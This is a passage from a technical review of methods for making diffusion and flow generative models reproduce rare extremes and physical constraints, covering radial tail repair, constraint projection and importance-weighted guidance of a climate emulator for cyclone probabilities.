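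The scan covers 30 candidate thresholds. With 5,000 samples, the lowest threshold keeps the largest 30% and the highest keeps the largest 6%, or 300 samples. Cherkaoui and colleagues place the start of the tail where the average p-value crosses 0.4. They do this separately for the real and generated samples and use the larger of the two radii, so both distributions should be in their tails beyond it.

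With these settings, the scan cannot place the start of either tail above the 94th percentile of that sample, because fewer than 300 points would remain. Reaching the 99th percentile would take 30,000 samples. The subsamples are also small, with 30 points at the highest threshold and 150 at the lowest. With 30 points in 150 dimensions, the test can detect only strong dependence, so an average above 0.4 is weak evidence of independence. Because larger subsamples make the test more sensitive, the average can fall as the threshold moves inwards even if the dependence stays the same.

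### Fitting both tails with the Hill estimator

Above the threshold $u$, the method fits a Pareto tail to each set of radii. If $R$ follows a Pareto law above $u$, then $\log(R/u)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The Hill estimator averages these logarithms over the $N$ radii that exceed $u$ and takes the reciprocal:

$$\hat\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{R_i > u} \log\frac{R_i}{u}\right]^{-1}.$$

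Suppose the threshold is 10 and four radii exceed it: 12, 15, 20 and 40. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 0.67, and the estimated tail index is the reciprocal of this average, 1.5.

The fitted probability of exceeding a radius $r$ is then

$$\hat S(r) = \hat\pi \left(\frac{r}{u}\right)^{-\hat\alpha},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the share of all samples that lie beyond $u$. Each tail therefore takes only two numbers. This is why a few hundred extreme samples can be enough where a network needs many more. The network has to learn the shape of the tail, while the Hill estimator assumes the shape and estimates only how fast it falls.

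An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so if the tail is exactly Pareto, the average logarithm has a standard error of $(1/\alpha)/\sqrt{N}$. With a true index of 2 and 300 exceedances, the average is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.029, and most estimates of the index fall between about 1.9 and 2.1. Lowering the threshold reduces the random error by supplying more exceedances, but it biases the estimate by including samples where the power law fits less well.

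### Moving the samples outwards

The correction gives each generated radius the real radius of the same rarity. Let $P$ stand for the real distribution and $Q$ for the generator's. The new radius $T(r)$ is the solution of $\hat S_P(T(r)) = \hat S_Q(r)$, which is

$$T(r) = u\left(\frac{\hat\pi_P}{\hat\pi_Q}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha_P}\left(\frac{r}{u}\right)^{\hat\alpha_Q/\hat\alpha_P}.$$

Multiplying the whole sample by $T(r)/r$ moves it along the line from the origin, so the direction stays the same.

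For example, if 5% of both the real and generated distributions lies beyond a threshold radius of 10, and the tail index is 2 for the real data and 4 for the generated data, the map is $T(r) = 10\,(r/10)^2$. It moves a radius of 20 to 40 and a radius of 100 to 1,000. The generator exceeds 20 with probability $0.05 \times 2^{-4}$, or about 0.3%, so its corrected samples exceed 40 with that probability, as real events do. Before the correction, only about 0.02% of its samples exceeded 40.

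If the Hill estimator had returned 2.5 for the real index, the exponent would be 1.6 instead of 2. The radius of 20 would become about 30, which is 24% too small, and the radius of 100 would become about 398, which is 60% too small. After this correction, events beyond 1,000 would occur at a tenth of their true rate. With 300 exceedances from an exact Pareto tail, an error this large is about three and a half standard errors and therefore unlikely. With 50 exceedances, it is less than one and a half standard errors, and a bad threshold can cause it at any sample size. Even an ordinary error matters far into the tail. With 300 exceedances, an estimate one standard error too high or too low would turn the radius of 100 into about 770 or 1,300, respectively, instead of 1,000.

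Unlike the plain formula, the method phases in the correction between $u$ and $1.25u$, which prevents an abrupt jump at the threshold. It also leaves a sample unchanged where the formula would shrink its radius. Because it only moves samples outwards, it cannot correct a generator that produces too many extremes.

The share of samples beyond the threshold does not change either, because no sample crosses it. If the threshold is 10, and 6% of real events but only 3% of generated ones exceed it, then 3% of the repaired samples will still exceed it. If both tail indices are 2, the map multiplies radii by $\sqrt 2$ once it is fully active, and the repaired frequencies match the real ones only beyond about 18.

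### What the theory guarantees

Proposition 1 in Cherkaoui and colleagues' preprint concerns the ideal map, which is built from exact tail probabilities instead of estimates. If the real and generated distributions are both regularly varying, the corrected distribution has the real tail index, and its radii exceed every sufficiently large value with the correct probability. Its directions are still those of the generator, so the corrected extremes fully match the real ones only if the generator's $H$ was already correct.

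The rescaled samples can still mislead if their directions are wrong. Suppose that real storms hit two cities equally and the generator's storms hit only one. At a radius of 1,000, a real storm brings 707 units of rain to each city, or 1,414 in total, while a generated storm brings 1,000 units to one city and none to the other. The radius is correct, but an engineer who used the generated storms to plan for a river that drains both cities would underestimate the total rain by 29%.

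Theorem 2 covers the map with estimated parameters. It assumes that both tails approach a power law at a polynomial rate, so that the relative gap at radius $r$ is at most a constant times $r^{-\rho}$. Up to constants, and with high probability, the error for all radii between $u$ and $r$ is then at most

$$|\log \hat T - \log T| \lesssim \left(m_P^{-1/2} + m_Q^{-1/2} + u^{-\rho}\right)(1 + \log r) + u^{-\rho_*}.$$

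Here $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the expected numbers of real and generated samples beyond the threshold. The terms containing them are the random error, $u^{-\rho}$ is the bias of the Hill estimator, and the last term comes from treating an approximate power law as exact.

The factor $\log r$ means that the error grows with extrapolation to larger radii. This is the error in the logarithm of the radius, so the error in the radius itself can grow as a power of $r$. In the worked example, the misestimated exponent multiplies the correct radius by $(r/10)^{-0.4}$, which is 0.76 at $r = 20$, 0.40 at $r = 100$ and 0.16 at $r = 1{,}000$.

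More data reduces the error slowly, because the threshold has to rise with the sample size to keep the bias down. If both radii in the worked example came from Student distributions, a common heavy-tailed family, the best rate in the preprint would be $n^{-1/4}$, ignoring the logarithm, so halving the error would take 16 times as many samples. The theorem also gives no error bound for a particular data set, and its constants depend on the unknown tails.

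The result assumes a threshold fixed in advance or chosen on separate data, but in the experiments the scan and the fit used the same 5,000 samples. Cherkaoui and colleagues leave a guarantee for their scan to future work because its successive tests depend strongly on one another.

A larger gap is that both results assume the generator's output already has a power-law tail, only with the wrong index. But a diffusion model that starts from Gaussian noise and has a bounded slope produces a light tail, which has no such index. The ideal map still matches radii and preserves directions in this case, according to the preprint's appendix. The fitted map, however, raises the radius to a fixed power, and no fixed power turns a Gaussian-type tail into a power law. The squaring in the worked example would turn it into an exponential tail.

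A hypothetical case shows how this could matter. Suppose real radii have a tail index of 2 and 6% of them exceed 10. Suppose also that the generated radii satisfy $P(R > r) = e^{-r^2/35.5}$, so about 6% of them also exceed 10. With unlimited samples, the Hill estimate of the generator's tail index would be about 7.2, and the map would raise $r/10$ to the power 3.6.

| Probability of a larger radius | Real radius | Generated radius | After correction |
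|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24 | 13 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | 16 | 51 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 775 | 20 | 128 |

The correction is nearly exact at 1 in 100, because the fit reflects that region. Farther into the tail, it helps but falls well short. A trained diffusion model may have steep enough slopes to imitate a power law over a much wider range, so how far out the correction works has to be tested.

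### The experiments

Cherkaoui and colleagues tested the method on five data sets. Two are synthetic and use stable distributions whose power-law tails have an index of 1.7. One of these is a single distribution in 150 dimensions that looks the same in every direction, and the other is a mixture of 16 such distributions of unequal size. Two more contain hourly rainfall, one for 150 cities in the eastern United States and the other for 150 in the west. The last contains the final sizes, in acres, of US wildfires from 1992 to 2024.

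| Data | Numbers per sample | Evaluation samples | Rarest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable distribution | 150 | 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Stable mixture | 150 | 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rainfall, each region | 150 | 65,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wildfire size | 1 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Cherkaoui and colleagues trained each generator on 25,000 samples. The repair used 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples. For the rainfall and wildfire data, the real samples came from the training set. They applied the repair to DDPM, a standard diffusion model, and to DDIM, which uses the same trained network but adds no fresh noise during sampling. For comparison, they trained DLPM and t-EDM, two diffusion models that use heavy-tailed noise.

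The main score is the tail-coverage error. For each coordinate $j$, such as one city, it takes the value $t_j(p)$ that a fraction $p$ of the real evaluation samples exceed. It then compares the shares of generated and real samples beyond this value and averages over the $d$ coordinates:

$$\text{TCE}(p) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\log\frac{\hat S_{\text{gen},j}(p) + \varepsilon}{\hat S_{\text{real},j}(p) + \varepsilon}\right|, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-12}.$$

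Zero is a perfect score. If every coordinate exceeds its threshold twice as often as it should, or half as often, the score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids the logarithm of zero, but it strongly affects the score when some coordinates have no generated samples beyond the threshold. At the 1-in-1,000 level, each such coordinate contributes $\log 10^9$, or 20.7, before averaging. If 5 of 150 coordinates have no such samples and the other 145 are perfect, the score is also 0.69.

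On both synthetic data sets, DDPM and DDIM were reasonably accurate up to about the 1-in-10,000 level and produced too few extremes beyond it. The repair substantially reduced this shortfall. But the 5,000 samples used for the fit contain almost nothing rarer than 1 in 5,000. If the uncorrected model is accurate up to that level, the two fitted tails can differ only slightly, so the correction beyond that level extrapolates from a small difference.

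The synthetic targets also suit the method. In the first, radius and direction are independent at every distance, so the main assumption holds. Even pure Gaussian noise has the right directions here, so a test on this target cannot show whether preserving the generator's directions was worthwhile.

The repair also substantially reduced the tail-coverage error for rainfall in both regions. The rarest level tested was 1 in 1,000, a threshold that a city exceeds in roughly nine hours a year. This is far more common than a once-in-a-century storm, so applying the result to such a storm requires extrapolation. The hours were also split at random, so hours from the same storm can be in both the training and the evaluation data. The result therefore does not show how the repair would perform on storms from later years.

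None of the scores measures whether the generated storms hit the right combinations of cities. Cherkaoui and colleagues also report errors for the radius and for the largest value in each sample, and they interpret the largest-value error as evidence about joint extremes. But the largest value doesn't show how many cities flooded. A more direct test would compare the directions of the real and generated samples beyond the threshold, which the method already computes.

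To check whether the repair had changed the bulk of the distribution, the authors measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between whole sets of samples. It hardly changed for rainfall but rose on the first synthetic data set, even though the repair leaves every sample below the threshold unchanged. Moving a few samples very far can affect this distance, so it is a poor measure of whether the bulk has stayed the same.

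The published results come from a single training and evaluation run per data set, because repeating tests with 5 million samples would have taken a lot of computation. The comparison also omits methods that transform the data, such as Pachebat's tail annealing. Tail annealing checks each variable and compresses only those that need it, whereas the radial repair stretches all variables in a sample by the same factor.

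### The zero-network control

A model that starts from heavy-tailed noise can produce extremes without learning anything about the data. An earlier benchmark, *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026), measures this effect by setting every network parameter to zero and keeping the rest of the sampling procedure. The output of this zero-network control reflects only the noise and the sampler. If a trained model has the same tail as its control, training contributed nothing to the tail.

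On the synthetic data, the trained t-EDM barely differed from its control in the far tail, so its good tail coverage came from the noise and the sampler, which happened to produce about the right number of extremes. DLPM differed from its control, so it had learned something, but its tail was still inaccurate.

This is a reason for caution about the tail-coverage error as well as t-EDM. The score counts extremes whether a model learned them from data or had them built in. The same limitation applies when scoring the repair, because its far tail comes largely from an assumed power law. A comparable control would apply the radial correction to untrained noise to measure how much of the improvement depends on the trained generator.

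The two studies report different results for DLPM on rainfall in the eastern region. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, DLPM recovered the tail much better than it did on the synthetic data, but in the repair preprint it stayed close to its control. The earlier study trained on 20,000 samples instead of 25,000 and used a larger network for rainfall, and both studies report a single final run. The ranking of methods on this data set may therefore depend on the set-up or on chance.

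### Overcorrection on wildfires

Each wildfire sample is a single number, so it has no direction and the independence test does not apply. With the same 25,000 training samples, DLPM and t-EDM both clearly differed from their controls and recovered a useful part of the tail. Cherkaoui and colleagues infer that the models failed in 150 dimensions mainly because they had too little data for so many dimensions, and less because of their design.

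The repair did less well here. It corrected the shortage of extremes at some levels but produced too many very large fires farther into the tail. The tail-coverage error uses an absolute value, so it does not distinguish a shortage from an excess. The appendix therefore also reports a signed version, which is negative for too few extremes and positive for too many. The authors attribute the excess to fitting an exact power law to data that follow one only approximately.

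The fit relies on moderately large fires, because the tail starts somewhere within the largest 6% to 30%. If the tail becomes lighter farther out, perhaps because the largest fires run out of fuel, extrapolation exaggerates the extremes. For example, if the true index is 1 up to 100 times the threshold and 1.5 beyond it, a power law with an index of 1 makes fires more than 10,000 times the threshold ten times too common. The map has no upper limit, so it can also generate fires larger than the area available to burn.

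Cherkaoui and colleagues could detect the excess because they had a million fire records for evaluation, about 100 of which lie beyond the 1-in-10,000 level. A user with 5,000 records would expect fewer than one beyond it, too few to tell whether the rescaling repaired the tail or overcorrected it.

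## Projecting samples onto physical constraints

Radial Tail Repair uses a few hundred extreme data points to estimate how far to move samples. Projection instead relies on a known physical law, such as conservation of mass, and moves each sample to the nearest state that obeys it.

### Finding the nearest valid state

Let $x$ be the list of numbers that describes a state, and let $c(x)$ measure how far the state violates the law, so that valid states satisfy $c(x) = 0$. The projection of a sample $x_0$ is

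$$\Pi(x_0) = \arg\min_x \|x - x_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } c(x) = 0.$$

If the law fixes the total mass, projection spreads the error evenly over the grid cells. Four cells with masses 3, 1, 2 and 6 add up to 12, so if the total should be 10, each cell loses 0.5. If the law fixes the energy, measured as the sum of squares, projection multiplies every value in the state by the same number.

Most other nonlinear laws need an iterative solver. A common choice repeats the step

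$$x \leftarrow x - J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} c(x),$$

where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of $c$, until the violation is negligible. Kolli, Xenakis and colleagues (2026), in *SNAP-FM*, note that a linear law often takes only one matrix solve, whereas repeated projection onto a nonlinear law can dominate the cost of sampling. Their software saves time because most physical laws link only a few of the unknowns. On a grid with 128 points in space and 100 in time, a law about a single moment involves at most 128 of the 12,800 unknowns.

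After projection, anyone can evaluate $c$ on an output and confirm that it is zero, up to rounding or the solver's tolerance. This check needs no real data and, unlike a statistical certificate, applies to each sample. But it covers only the laws included in $c$. For example, if the projection subtracts 0.5 from a cell with a mass of 0.2, the mass becomes negative, unless the user also requires masses to be positive.

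In *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling*, Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic example, reconstructing solutions of the Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, from a few noisy measurements. A diffusion model with projection conserved mass and energy but added high-frequency ripples that made the states physically implausible.

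### A valid sample with the wrong probability

Suppose a generator draws points in the plane from an isotropic normal distribution centred at (1, 0), with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. The constraint requires every point to lie on the unit circle, so projection moves each point along the ray from the origin to the circle. Most points land near (1, 0), and the rare outcome is landing near (−1, 0), on the opposite side.

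The density of projected points at angle $\theta$ adds up all the draws along that ray:

$$p_{\text{proj}}(\theta) = \int_0^\infty \frac{r}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2 - 2r\cos\theta + 1}{2\sigma^2}\right)dr.$$

At the far side, where $\theta = \pi$, this is about 0.0034. Conditioning the same normal distribution on the circle means keeping only the draws that already lie within a very thin ring around it. On the circle $r = 1$, so the only part of the exponent that varies is $\cos\theta/\sigma^2 = 4\cos\theta$, and

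$$p_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = \frac{e^{4\cos\theta}}{2\pi I_0(4)},$$

where $I_0(4) \approx 11.3$ is a value of a Bessel function that makes the total probability 1. At the far side this is about 0.00026.

| | Projection | Conditioning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at the near side | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Probability of the far half | 2.3% | 0.76% | 3.0 |
| Density at the far side | 0.0034 | 0.00026 | 13 |

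Every projected point satisfies the law exactly and the common outcomes are almost right, but the rare outcome is about 13 times too likely. This happens because a draw only has to fall slightly beyond the origin to be projected to the far side. The origin is two standard deviations from the centre of the distribution, while the far side is four. The draws that project to the far side start an average of 0.34 from the origin, so projection moves them an average of 0.66.

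This problem can also occur with a linear constraint. Suppose two cells have independent normal errors, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and their total mass is known. Conditioning on the total attributes most of any imbalance to the second cell, because its value is less certain. This leaves the first cell with a standard deviation of 0.95. Projection splits the imbalance evenly, which gives the first cell a standard deviation of 1.58. The chance that the first cell exceeds its mean by more than 4 is about 0.6% under projection, compared with 0.001% under conditioning. Measuring each cell's distance in units of its own standard deviation fixes the problem in this example. The nearest point always depends on such a choice of units, for instance when a state contains both temperatures and pressures.

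### The co-area factor

A curve has zero probability under any smooth distribution in the plane, so the exact conditional law on the curve must be defined as a limit over ever thinner bands around it. This law depends on the shape of the bands. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation* that the band should contain all states with $|c(x)| \le \varepsilon$, because simulations satisfy physical equations only up to a small residual.

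Such a band is narrow where $c$ changes quickly. Its width is about $2\varepsilon/\|\nabla c(x)\|$, where $\|\nabla c\|$ is the length of the gradient, so the correct density along the surface is proportional to $\pi(x)/\|\nabla c(x)\|$, where $\pi$ is the generator's density. With several constraints, this becomes

$$p^\star(x) \propto \pi(x)\,\big[\det(JJ^\top)\big]^{-1/2}.$$

The extra term is the co-area factor, which researchers in molecular dynamics know as the Fixman correction.

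For example, suppose a state consists of a velocity $v$ and an energy $e$ that must satisfy $e = v^2$. With $c = e - v^2$, the gradient has length $\sqrt{1 + 4v^2}$, which is 1 at $v = 0$ and about 4.1 at $v = 2$. A sampler that left out the factor would make states near $v = 2$ about 4.1 times too common relative to those near $v = 0$, and the error would be largest for the fastest states.

The factor depends on how the law is written as well as on which states obey it. For example, dividing $c$ by $1 + v^2$ leaves the valid states unchanged but changes the gradient, and so the weights. The user therefore has to choose which form of the residual should have the same tolerance everywhere.

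On the circle, $c = r^2 - 1$ has a gradient of length 2 at every point, so the factor is constant and has no effect. The 13-fold error therefore comes entirely from moving samples too far. The circle and the two cells show that projection can be biased even with a constant factor, unless the moves are short compared with the spread of the valid states. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' conclusion that projection is unbiased whenever the factor is constant.

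Their corrected sampler, CoCoS, moves along the surface of valid states. At each step it proposes a random move along the surface's tangent, projects back onto the surface, and accepts or rejects the result with a Metropolis rule that includes the co-area factor. Xu and colleagues drew reference samples by rejection, keeping only draws with a tiny residual. They measured errors as a Wasserstein distance, the average distance samples must move to turn one set into the other.

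One test had four variables and a quadratic constraint. The other, a Darcy flow problem with eight variables, used three pressure measurements to infer how easily fluid passes through a material.

| Samples compared with the reference | Four variables | Darcy flow |
|---|---|---|
| A second reference set | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| CoCoS | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| CoCoS without the factor | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Nearest-point projection | 0.037 | 0.31 |

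The factor matters, but most of the projection error in the Darcy problem comes from something else. Without the factor, the sampler's standard deviations were off by only 3%, while those from projection were off by 96%. The generator in that problem describes what was known before the measurements, so projection has to move many samples a long way. This also explains why importance weights based on the factor alone did not help. On the four-variable problem, they raised the error of projection from 0.037 to 0.066.

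For a Burgers problem in which the gradient varied little, the three methods had similar errors, between 1.8 and 2.3 times the sampling noise. CoCoS also has to run a chain for every new set of measurements. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues trained a separate flow model. For the Darcy problem, training took about 90 seconds and each query then took 56 milliseconds, but the flow model's average error was 5.7 times the sampling noise, compared with 2.3 for CoCoS.

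### Projecting at the end or at every step

Diffusion and flow models also allow projection during sampling. In *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, Trupin and Xue (2026) argue that projecting only at the end is too late. Each step depends on the current state, so once a path leaves the valid states, all later steps start from states that a constrained path would never visit.

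The argument against projecting at every step is equally good. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chance-Constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-Aware Generation* that the early states are mostly noise, and the physical law applies only to finished samples. Enforcing it on noisy states can distort everything that follows.

They tested this on a problem with a known answer. The generator was a mixture of two normal distributions in the plane, and the constraint required samples to lie on one of two vertical lines. The correct conditional distribution puts about 23% of its probability on the left line. Moving finished samples to the nearest line should put about 15% there, which agrees with the reported error of 0.080. Projection makes the less likely outcome too rare here, the opposite of its effect on the circle.

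| Method | Wasserstein distance | Error in the probability of each line |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at every step | 1.026 | 0.231 |
| Predict, project and interpolate (ECI) | 2.695 | 0.152 |
| Projection at the end | 0.671 | 0.080 |
| Chance-constrained flow matching | 0.412 | 0.025 |

ECI estimates the finished sample from the current noisy state, projects the estimate onto the constraints, and interpolates back to the current noise level. It had the worst Wasserstein distance, while simply projecting the sample at the end beat both older methods that intervene during sampling.

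Trupin and Xue's adaptive scheduling mainly saves computation. The method uses trial runs to estimate the typical violation at each step. The sampler then projects only when the violation exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many steps and projections remain. On a diffusion model that plans paths around obstacles, this recovered 71% of the benefit of projecting at every step with a quarter of the usual projections. Spacing the same number of projections evenly recovered 51%.

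But Trupin and Xue define that benefit as closeness to the every-step sampler, and the two-line test shows that this sampler can be further from the correct distribution than projection at the end. The 71% therefore measures how much work the schedule saves, not whether its samples have the right probabilities. The schedule also did not always improve the final state, which in one test on rigid-body motion was 19% farther from the every-step result than with even spacing.

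### Loosening the constraint while the sample is noisy

Chance-constrained flow matching, which did best on the two lines, starts with a loose constraint and tightens it during sampling. In flow matching, the state at time $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_0$ is the initial noise, so the finished sample is $x_1 = (x_t - (1-t)x_0)/t$. Liang and colleagues replace $x_0$ with fresh random noise and require the resulting $x_1$ to satisfy the physical law with probability at least $\alpha = t^n/2$, where $n$ sets how quickly the constraint tightens.

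This has an exact solution when the limit is linear and the noise is Gaussian. The limit on $x_t/t$ loosens by $-\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|a\|\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $a$ contains the coefficients of the limit and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Halfway through sampling, with $n = 1$ and $\|a\| = 1$, the limit is looser by 0.67. At $t = 1$ the loosening is zero, so the last step is an ordinary projection.

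Liang and colleagues also tested the method on two physical equations, with 1,000 test trajectories for each. The table shows the squared error of the average solution, multiplied by 100. Physics-Constrained Flow Matching (PCFM) extends ECI to nonlinear laws.

| Method | Reaction–diffusion | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.3 | 15 |
| Projection at every step | 8.1 | 10 |
| PCFM | 3.6 | 17 |
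| Chance-constrained flow matching | 3.3 | 8 |

All three constrained methods matched the required initial state exactly and conserved the required quantity to about 14 decimal places, so constraint error does not distinguish them. Their ranking by accuracy changed with the equation. Projection at every step was the worst method on reaction–diffusion and the second best on Navier–Stokes. On reaction–diffusion, PCFM took about 28 times as long as unconstrained sampling, and the chance-constrained method was about 30% faster than PCFM. Neither test included projection only at the end, which would have achieved the same constraint error with the least computation.

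### Adding noise again after each projection

*Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) also intervenes during sampling, but projects through the denoiser, the network that predicts a finished sample from a noisy state. The method adjusts the noisy state until the denoiser's prediction satisfies the physical law, adds fresh noise to that prediction, and repeats the process several times at each noise level. Because every correction passes through the network, the sample tends to keep looking like the training data.

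This procedure would converge to the correct constrained distribution if it drew a random valid sample from all those compatible with the current noisy state. The actual method uses a single best guess instead, which leaves a bias that more repetitions cannot remove.

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves, 82.7% of the samples met the tolerance, compared with at most 1% for the six other methods. The continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes both a wrong average and a wrong spread, was 0.177, compared with 0.206 for the next best method. Sampling took 80 seconds, while the next best method took 398 and the fastest took 26.

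In a set of two-dimensional tests, Predict-Project-Renoise outperformed the other methods only on constraint error. It met the tolerance for 79% of samples, compared with 32% for the next best method, but it tied on distributional accuracy with a method that took a quarter of the time.

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also used a global weather model with about 100 million numbers per state. They constrained each 24-hour sequence to match the recorded weather at noon. For temperature, the average of 32 samples was off by 1.40 degrees, compared with 1.54 for the next best method. The ratio of the samples' spread to this error should be close to 1, but it was only 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the next best method. Samples with too little spread understate the chance of temperatures far from their average.

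### Keeping a free copy and a valid copy

Split augmented Langevin sampling keeps two copies of each sample to separate exploration from enforcing the constraint. One copy follows Langevin dynamics, taking small steps towards higher probability with random noise added. The other copy always satisfies the physical constraint and is used as the output. A spring-like force pulls the copies together, and a third variable accumulates the remaining gap and corrects for it.

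Blanke and colleagues tested this on simulated fields with 10,000 grid points and two typical patterns. They required a high energy that only one of the patterns can reach naturally. Langevin sampling with a projection at every step gave every field the correct energy but left many in the wrong pattern, because the projection can scale up any field to the required energy. The split method closely matched a reference distribution obtained by rejection sampling, although the comparison used only histograms and did not include a numerical measure of error.

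The proof of the convergence rate assumes that the set of valid states is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two valid states contains only valid states. States with a fixed energy lie on a sphere, which is not convex, so the proof does not cover this test.

### When simple projection is enough

The failures above mostly involve generators that had not learned the constraint, so projection had to move their samples far. When a generator is trained only on states that satisfy the constraint, its samples should already be close to valid. The target in this case is the real distribution, not the generator's own distribution conditioned on the constraint.

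In that case, projection cannot do much harm on average. Pair each generated sample $X$ with a real state $Y$. Because $\Pi(X)$ is the nearest valid state to $X$, it is no farther from $X$ than $Y$ is, and therefore

$$\|\Pi(X) - Y\| \le \|\Pi(X) - X\| + \|X - Y\| \le 2\,\|X - Y\|.$$

Projection can at most double the Wasserstein distance to the real distribution. If the valid states form a convex set, as they do for mass conservation, projection cannot increase the distance, according to a theorem that Liang and colleagues credit to Blanke and colleagues. Projecting after sampling also takes little compute for linear laws, needs no access to the sampling steps, and meets the constraint exactly. It is therefore a good method to try first. It is also worth recording how far each sample moves, because long moves suggest that the probabilities may be wrong.

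The probability of rare states can be badly wrong even when the average distance is small. On the circle, projection puts about 0.12% of samples within 10 degrees of the far side, while conditioning puts about 0.009% there. Correcting this 13-fold error means moving about 0.11% of samples a distance of at most 2, so the error adds at most about 0.002 to the Wasserstein distance. That is half the sampling noise in Xu and colleagues' four-variable test.

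None of these studies' main results includes a separate error for rare states. The high-energy test comes closest, because projection fills a pattern that should be nearly empty. The two-line test measures the probability of a less likely outcome, but at 23% that outcome is not rare.

Rejection sampling could provide a direct test in small problems. On the circle, with a tolerance of 0.01, about one draw in 660,000 is both close enough to the circle and within 10 degrees of the far side. Collecting 100 such draws would take about 66 million attempts, which is easy with two variables but not with a weather model with 100 million variables.

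## Estimating cyclone and heatwave probabilities with a steered climate emulator

A climate emulator is a generator that learns from weather records or climate simulations and produces new atmospheric states much faster than a physical simulation. The simplest way to estimate the probability of an extreme event with an emulator is to draw many states and count. If the event has probability $p$, the count in $N$ independent draws averages $Np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

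$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Estimating an event's probability with an error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, so an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs about 10 million sampled states. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's emulator cBottle takes about 15 seconds to generate each state on one high-end processor. Generating 10 million states would take that processor nearly five years.

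### Steering the draws and weighting them back

The alternative is to steer the generator towards the event and then give each sample an importance weight that corrects for the steering. For example, suppose the generator draws from a standard normal distribution and the event is a value above 4. This has a probability of about 0.00003, and estimating it by counting would take 3.2 million draws for a 10% error. If we shift the mean of the draws to 4, about half of them exceed 4. We weight each draw $x$ above 4 by the ratio of the original density to the shifted one, $e^{8-4x}$, and give the other draws zero weight. The average weight estimates the probability of the event. The variance of a single weight is about 4.5 times the square of that probability, so 450 draws are enough for a 10% error.

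Stronger steering can require many more draws. With the mean at 8, nearly every draw exceeds 4, but reaching a 10% error takes 1.1 million draws. Under the original distribution, most values above 4 are only slightly above it. The shifted generator rarely produces these values, and their weights are enormous compared with the rest. A draw at 4 has a weight of 1, while a draw at 8 has a weight of about $10^{-14}$. Good steering therefore produces the event in the form it usually takes under the original generator.

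Grover and colleagues had to learn their classifier weights from real tail data. Here both densities belong to the same generator, with and without steering, so we can calculate their ratio without real data. (We can do the same with language models, which give a probability for every word fragment.) But this gives the event's probability under the generator, which may differ from its real probability.

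### Cyclones near Miami

*Climate in a Bottle* (2025) introduced cBottle, a diffusion model that generates a state of the global atmosphere from sea surface temperatures, the date and the time of day. Its training data were ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model, and simulations by the climate model ICON. Manshausen and colleagues used its coarse version, with a resolution of about 100 km, to estimate how often a tropical cyclone is near Miami in September.

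Let $D(x,\sigma)$ be the denoiser's prediction of the finished state from a state $x$ with noise level $\sigma$. Sampling follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

from high noise to low. To steer it towards a condition $y$, such as a cyclone near Miami, one can use Bayes' rule:

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x).$$

The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right. For the second, cBottle has a classifier that estimates the probability of a cyclone at each location from a noisy state. Guidance shifts the state in the direction that raises the classifier's output for Miami.

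The next step is to calculate how likely each finished sample was, with and without the push. The sampling equation has no randomness after the initial noise, so it can run backwards from a finished state $x_0$ to the noise $x_T$ that would have produced it. The density of the noise is a known Gaussian. Along the way, the flow squeezes or stretches the space around the state, which raises or lowers the density. The rate of stretching is the divergence of the velocity $v$, so

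$$\log p(x_0) = \log p(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v \; dt.$$

Computing the divergence exactly would require a derivative for every variable in the atmosphere, so Manshausen and colleagues estimate it from three random directions at each step. They run the calculation from the same finished sample once with guidance in the velocity and once without it. The sample's weight is the unguided density divided by the guided density.

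In their experiments, strong guidance caused the same problem as the mean of 8 in the example. At full strength, almost every sample contained a cyclone, but similar samples had hugely different weights. They therefore reduced the strength to a tenth and applied the guidance only in a narrow range of noise levels, where cyclones take shape, which in practice meant a single sampling step.

The push had to be limited to a narrow range of the path. In a test with 704 samples, unguided sampling gave a cyclone frequency of 1.7%, and the narrow push gave a weighted estimate of 2.0%. Pushing along the whole path gave an impossible 133% at the same strength and 0.1% at a weaker strength. In both failures, one sample dominated the total.

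The main experiment used 4,677 guided and 4,677 unguided states for the Septembers of 1980 to 2018. At the strictest threshold, where the classifier had to assign a cyclone a probability of at least 98%, the guided states produced 38 detections and the unguided states produced 6. A cyclone tracker that does not use the classifier confirmed all of these detections. The weighted estimate from the guided states agreed within one standard error with the estimate from counting unguided detections, and its relative uncertainty was 34%, compared with 41% for counting.

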